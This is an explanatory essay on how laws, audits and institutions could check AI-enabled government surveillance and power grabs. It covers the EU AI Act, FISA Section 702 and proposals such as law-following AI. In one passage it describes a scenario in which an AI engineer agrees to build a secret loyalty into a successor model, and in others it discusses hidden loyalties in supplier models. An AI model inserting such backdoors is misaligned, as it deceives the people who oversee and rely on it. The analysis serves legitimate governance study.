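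A ministry's AI logs could be better evidence than these older records, because a request in ordinary language often reveals its purpose, while a phone number reveals little about why someone searched for it. The system could also add a digital fingerprint of the previous entry to each new one, so that changing or deleting an entry would create a mismatch. A court or a parliamentary committee would need to hold copies of the fingerprints, because otherwise the ministry could alter an entry and recompute all the later fingerprints to match.

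Reading the logs would be manageable if a non-agentic model screened them first. Suppose a ministry makes a million requests a year, 500 of them abusive. An inspector who reads 1,000 at random has a 39% chance of finding at least one abusive request. If a model checks them all, and flags 90% of the abusive requests and 0.1% of the rest, the inspector has about 1,450 to read, of which 450 are abusive. At ten minutes each, that is six weeks' work. Most of the flags would be false alarms, as on a police list of likely protesters, but here a false alarm takes ten minutes of an inspector's time and doesn't lead to a police visit.

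An audit can't examine a system that the inspector doesn't know about. An official could secretly run an open-weight model on a few computers. Spending records might expose an attempt to watch every camera in the country, but not an analysis that costs a few hundred dollars. To discover a use that small, the inspector would probably need one of the official's colleagues to report it.

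## Which laws and institutions could hold the people in charge to account?

Courts, legislatures, regulators and company boards could all hold leaders to account, but their powers are weakest over secret government work and over leaders who can dismiss their overseers. The European Union bans several kinds of AI surveillance and scoring, but exempts national security. American law restricts the government's collection of data more than the inferences it may draw from data it already holds. Several proposals would close particular gaps, as long as someone independent of the leader can still enforce them.

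### What does the EU AI Act ban?

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, mainly regulates what people use AI for. Its bans therefore cover a harmful ranking whether or not the system that produced it has goals. They treat police uses very differently:

| What the police want to do | Position under the bans |
|---|---|
| Scrape faces from the web indiscriminately to build a recognition database | Banned |
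| Infer political opinions from people's faces | Banned, with an exception for some police sorting of biometric data |
| Infer political opinions from people's messages | No specific ban |
| Predict who will commit a crime from their profile or personality alone | Banned |
| Support a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime | Allowed |
| Predict which streets will have the most crime | Usually allowed |
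| Scan the faces of a crowd in real time | Banned, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing an imminent attack |

The EU AI Act bans only some crime forecasting, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. The law firm Freshfields notes that the ban doesn't cover predictions about places unless the police use location data to profile a person.

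Joining a protest isn't a crime, so this ban wouldn't cover the interior ministry official's list of likely protesters. The official might instead claim to be predicting riots. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of police who predict riots solely from biometric data such as facial features. But an official who also used past arrests could argue that the list didn't rely "solely" on profiling.

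The ban on social scoring fits the list better. It covers scoring people on their behaviour or personality when the score leads to bad treatment that is either in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did. Sending the police to someone's door because of their shopping and phone calls would probably count, but a court would have to decide.

A company that breaks these bans faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its turnover, according to AlgorithmWatch. But each EU country decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies, so the ministry might pay much less than its supplier, or nothing.

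### How far does the national security exclusion reach?

*Article 2 Scope* of the EU AI Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether an intelligence agency or a private contractor does the work.

Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) explains why governments can't claim the exception for anything they like. The EU's highest court defines national security as protection against activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. Ordinary disorder, even when serious, is a matter of public security, and the act still applies to it. A march about food prices is clearly a public security matter, though an official could call its organisers foreign-backed extremists to claim the exception.

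Because of the word "exclusively", a system has to comply with the act if the police also use it for ordinary investigations. The court also ruled in 2020 that EU law still applies when a government makes private companies help with national security, so data protection law may cover records that came from a phone company. But somebody has to bring a case, which is hard when the use is secret. Verfassungsblog cites the scandal over the Pegasus spyware as a precedent for governments invoking national security to avoid oversight.

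### When do the other rules start?

In some cases, the act's bans would help an investigator less than its rules for high-risk uses, which include many in policing, border control and the courts. These rules require logs, human oversight and technical documentation, with exceptions for law enforcement. But in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready.

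| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans on social scoring, some crime prediction and the other uses above |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as policing and border control |
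| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws already regulate |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities were already using |

Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) gives the August 2026 date. The last date leaves the largest gap, because a police force that installs a high-risk system in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change it has until August 2030 to comply, which may be after the next election.

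### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, drew up the first binding international treaty on AI. It addresses concentration of power more directly than the AI Act. The treaty, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), requires governments to try to prevent AI from being used to undermine the separation of powers, judicial independence and access to justice. They must also document systems that could significantly affect human rights, in enough detail for people to contest decisions made using them.

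The treaty doesn't cover national defence, and governments needn't apply it to national security work, though they must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions when doing that work. Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer quoted by SecurityWeek, thinks the treaty is so broad and "fraught with caveats" that it may be impossible to enforce effectively.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty isn't in force. It needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members. Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States and Britain, but only the EU has ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU isn't a member of the Council of Europe, so the treaty still needs all three ratifications from members.

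People in Europe can already bring cases under the European Convention on Human Rights, which has a court and no general exemption for national security. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), a man had protested alone in the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure, and police had apparently used facial recognition to identify and find him. The court ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. But Russia had already left the Council of Europe and stopped complying with the court's judgments, so the ruling did not restrain the Moscow police.

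### What limits the US government?

The Privacy Act of 1974 comes closest to forbidding the official's list. It bars federal agencies from keeping records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, including the right to protest. But it makes an exception for authorised law enforcement, and the official's lawyers would claim that exception.

People on the list would also struggle to sue. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the army's surveillance of civilian political activity because the plaintiffs complained only that it discouraged them from speaking. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), it rejected another surveillance case because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was about to intercept their communications, which is harder to prove when an agency keeps its surveillance secret.

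The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally stops the army from enforcing domestic law. But other laws let the armed forces share some information and equipment with the police. The act would therefore do much more to stop soldiers from making arrests than to stop a military analyst from using AI to suggest whom to arrest.

The main dispute in 2026 is over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress, explained it in an interview with Laperruque (2026), *Rep. Zoe Lofgren on FISA, Surveillance and the Fourth Amendment*. Section 702 lets the government collect the emails and calls of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each of them. When an American is at the other end, that person's messages enter the database too, and agencies can search them without a warrant. An FBI analyst looked up 19,000 political donors in this database. A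 language model could now summarise everything such a search returned.

Courts disagree about whether searching the database for an American requires a warrant. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled in 2025 that it does, which conflicts with the position of the special court that supervises the programme. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a bipartisan bill, would require a warrant except in emergencies. Its opponents in Congress say it would slow urgent investigations.

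Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it can continue until March 2027 because the court's existing approvals last until then. An expiry date is a useful safeguard because people who want to keep the power have to win a vote. They can weaken it by attaching the renewal to a bill that Congress can hardly reject. Guariglia (2026), in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*, says supporters of the programme are trying to do this with the defence bill or a bill to fund the government.

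### Stop agencies from buying their way around a warrant

Amodei wants Congress to end the bulk purchase of personal data for domestic surveillance and law enforcement. This would make it harder for an official to buy location and shopping records and have AI rank everyone in them.

If agencies needed a warrant instead, that would also limit how many people they could monitor, because a judge would have to review each application however fast AI could read the material. If 100 judges each worked eight hours a day, 250 days a year, and spent half an hour on each application, they could decide 400,000 applications a year. At that rate, they would need 625 years to consider 250 million adults one by one.

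Requiring a judge's approval works only if judges read applications carefully and can say no. The US court that handles foreign intelligence warrants rejected 11 of almost 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. The court was less passive than its rejection rate suggests. Its presiding judge said in 2013 that it had required substantial changes to about a quarter of applications over three months.

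A ban on agencies buying data is weakest where they can get the data without buying it. It wouldn't stop a tax office from giving its files to the police, for example. A company could also keep the raw data and sell only its conclusions, such as a "protest risk" score for each resident, so the law would have to cover those scores as well as the records behind them.

### Give people an AI as good as the government's

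Amodei also proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as any the government may use in that action. This would help people defend themselves if a government used AI to overwhelm its opponents with paperwork.

Suppose an agency uses AI to open 5,000 cases a year against small businesses instead of 500. If a lawyer charges $10,000 to defend each one, many owners will give up their licences, even when the agency's case is weak. An AI that found the mistakes in the agency's case and drafted a reply for $50 would let far more owners contest their cases. The agency would also have less reason to bring weak ones.

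Amodei suggests basing this right on the Sixth Amendment's guarantee of a lawyer, on due process or on the law that governs federal agencies. The Sixth Amendment covers only criminal prosecutions, so it wouldn't help someone facing a tax audit or deportation. Amodei's company would also profit from a rule that made the state pay for AI advice, though the state could use an open-weight model instead.

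The proposal's weakest point is that it gives people a model equal to the government's without giving them the same evidence. A defendant's AI can't explain why the government chose this defendant if it can't see the other files the government searched. Courts could order the government to disclose how it used AI to select the case. Even then, the right would apply only once the government took formal action, so it wouldn't help someone the police were secretly following.

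### Keep government AI out of party politics

Forethought recommends a rule against using government AI for partisan interests. Without one, a president's campaign could ask the government's best model how to defeat a rival, and the model could draw on tax and health records to answer.

The United States already has similar rules for people. The Hatch Act forbids federal employees from using their official authority to influence an election, but it exempts the president and vice-president. In 2019 the office that enforces it recommended that President Trump dismiss his adviser Kellyanne Conway for repeated violations, but he refused.

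A rule for AI would be weak if the person who benefited from breaking it decided the punishment. Motive would also be hard to prove, because an official can call an investigation of opposition donors a fraud inquiry. The opposition has the strongest reason to look for such abuses, so a better rule would let its representatives inspect the logs of officials' AI use. Similarly, an opposition member of Britain's parliament traditionally chairs the committee that examines public spending.

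### Buy from several suppliers

Forethought also proposes that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's systems can't give anyone control of the whole army. A government that relies on forecasts could protect itself in the same way, by getting them from more than one supplier.

Suppose each of three suppliers independently has a 5% chance of selling a secretly slanted predictor. Buying from all three instead of one raises the chance of getting at least one slanted predictor from 5% to 14%, but the chance that all three are slanted is only about one in 8,000. A ministry that put the same question to all three would usually have an unslanted answer to compare with any slanted one. This comparison fails if the three companies built their predictors on the same model.

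Having more suppliers would do little to restrain the government, and could help it replace a company that refused to assist with surveillance. The rule therefore works better against a disloyal supplier than against an abusive government. A government could reduce this problem by requiring every supplier to accept the same legal limits on how the AI is used.

### Build AI that refuses illegal orders

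The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should obey their principals only within the law. They call these agents law-following AI. Such an agent would refuse to falsify election results, even if the president ordered it to.

The proposal assumes that the system can refuse requests, which a pure predictor can't do. Its owner could add a guardrail that estimated the chance that a court would find a request illegal, and blocked the request if that chance was above some threshold, such as 50%. But even an accurate estimate gives little protection if the ruler has chosen the judges. If nine in ten judges would approve any request from the president, the guardrail should estimate a 10% chance that a court would find the request illegal, and let it through.

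Obeying the law may also be too weak a standard. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains an AI system to work as an engineer and follow any legal instruction. Its managers reject further ethical limits because those limits would reduce productivity. The system then agrees to build a secret loyalty into the next model, because no law forbids it. Forethought therefore recommends a separate rule against inserting secret loyalties.

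A legislature could pass such a rule in advance, and could also require government systems to keep logs and obey court orders. The hardest cases would still be those where a new law makes the abuse legal. Systems designed to obey every law could be used by a captured parliament to carry out the abuse, but allowing them to refuse a properly enacted law would mean letting them exercise an authority that nobody had given them.

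### Can boards, courts and employees restrain an AI company?

Amodei doubts that either governments or companies can safely have sole control of very capable AI, and thinks AI companies need more separation of power than ordinary firms. His example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its board. But when Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

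OpenAI was an important test of whether an independent board can hold a chief executive to account. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it couldn't run the company without its staff and investors, and it had barely explained its decision.

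This dispute shows that employees' cooperation can protect a chief executive from the board that is supposed to supervise him, though it doesn't show that the board was right. A board could prepare for such a dispute by having its own lawyers and technical staff, and by controlling access to the company's models.

Public officials had more success in 2025, when OpenAI planned to end its non-profit's control of the company. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped that part of the plan. The attorneys general had legal authority over the non-profit, and OpenAI's employees and investors couldn't replace them.

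Competition law can break up a company or make it share assets with rivals, but usually too late to stop a rapid accumulation of power. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. A judge ruled against Google in August 2024 and announced the remedies in September 2025, almost five years after the case began and well after ChatGPT had appeared. The judge ordered Google to share some data with rivals but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Competition law also protects customers from monopolies, so it doesn't address the case where five competing companies all sell surveillance to the same ministry.

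Employees may notice abuse years before a court does. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that Anthropic supported, protects some employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks. But it defines these as risks of mass casualties or at least $1 billion of damage. An employee who revealed that the company was helping an official track opponents would probably have to rely on other laws for protection.

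Companies can also discourage people from speaking out. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. It released former employees from these agreements after a public outcry.

Government whistleblowers can face much worse. Thomas Drake, a senior official at the National Security Agency, took his concerns about its surveillance to his superiors, an inspector general and congressional staff before he contacted a journalist. In 2010 the government charged him under the Espionage Act, and he faced up to 35 years in prison. The next year prosecutors dropped the original charges and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, but he had already lost his career. A future official who found a list of protesters would need a safe way to show it to someone outside the ministry.

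### What if a leader removes the safeguards?

A leader determined to seize power could dismiss the auditors, replace the judges and order the engineers to remove the safeguards. Forethought acknowledges this problem but replies that no single person can remove certain safeguards, such as technically enforced limits on use, and that others will be harder to remove if people already understand why they matter. A leader who has no easy opportunity for a coup may also never attempt one.

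Removing a safeguard can alert a leader's rivals. In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to parliament. About two and a half hours later, 190 of its 300 members voted unanimously to end it. The constitutional court removed Yoon from office the following April, and said soldiers' reluctance to carry out their orders had helped parliament hold the vote.

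The vote was close. Parliament needed 151 votes, and if the police had kept away 40 of the 190 members who voted, there would have been only 150. A non-agentic system that predicted each member's route to parliament might have made that possible, though someone would still have had to stop the members.

A warning also helps only if someone has the power and the will to respond. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US watchdog, reported in 2023 that agencies hadn't shown that warrantless searches for information about Americans were nearly as valuable as the overall Section 702 surveillance programme. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum. The dismissals were public, but more than 18 months later the board still couldn't issue new oversight reports, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

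People can't resist the removal of an AI safeguard if they don't notice it. An official who controls both a guardrail and its log can raise the threshold in seconds and lower it again the next day. Resistance also fails when a leader weakens each safeguard so gradually that no single step seems worth a crisis, or when the leader's party controls the legislature and gains from the change. So the rules should make removal slow and public. For example, they could require 30 days' notice to a court and the opposition before anyone changes the safeguards on a government model. A leader could break that rule too, but doing so would be a clear signal to the people whose help the leader still needed.

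### Could the rules themselves concentrate power?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. Large AI companies could do this by supporting rules that only they can afford to follow. If testing a model costs $5 million, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.01% of it on the test, while a company with $20 million would spend 25%. The smaller company may have to sell itself to the larger one.

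Central enforcement creates a similar risk, because a company has only one office to win over. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office now has sole authority over many systems whose provider also built the underlying model. It can inspect companies and impose daily penalties. However, a single office with enough experts may stand up to a large company better than 27 small regulators.

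Governments can also use rules against companies that resist them, as the Pentagon did when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. A government that can block dangerous models could use that power to punish a developer whose models criticised the president.

These dangers are greater for some safeguards than for others. If Congress required a warrant for data that agencies buy, judges would gain a little power and the agencies would lose some. But an agency that could license every advanced model would have power over the whole industry, including the companies that supply the political opposition. Licensing would therefore need a much stronger justification, and a court should be able to overturn a refusal before it puts the developer out of business.
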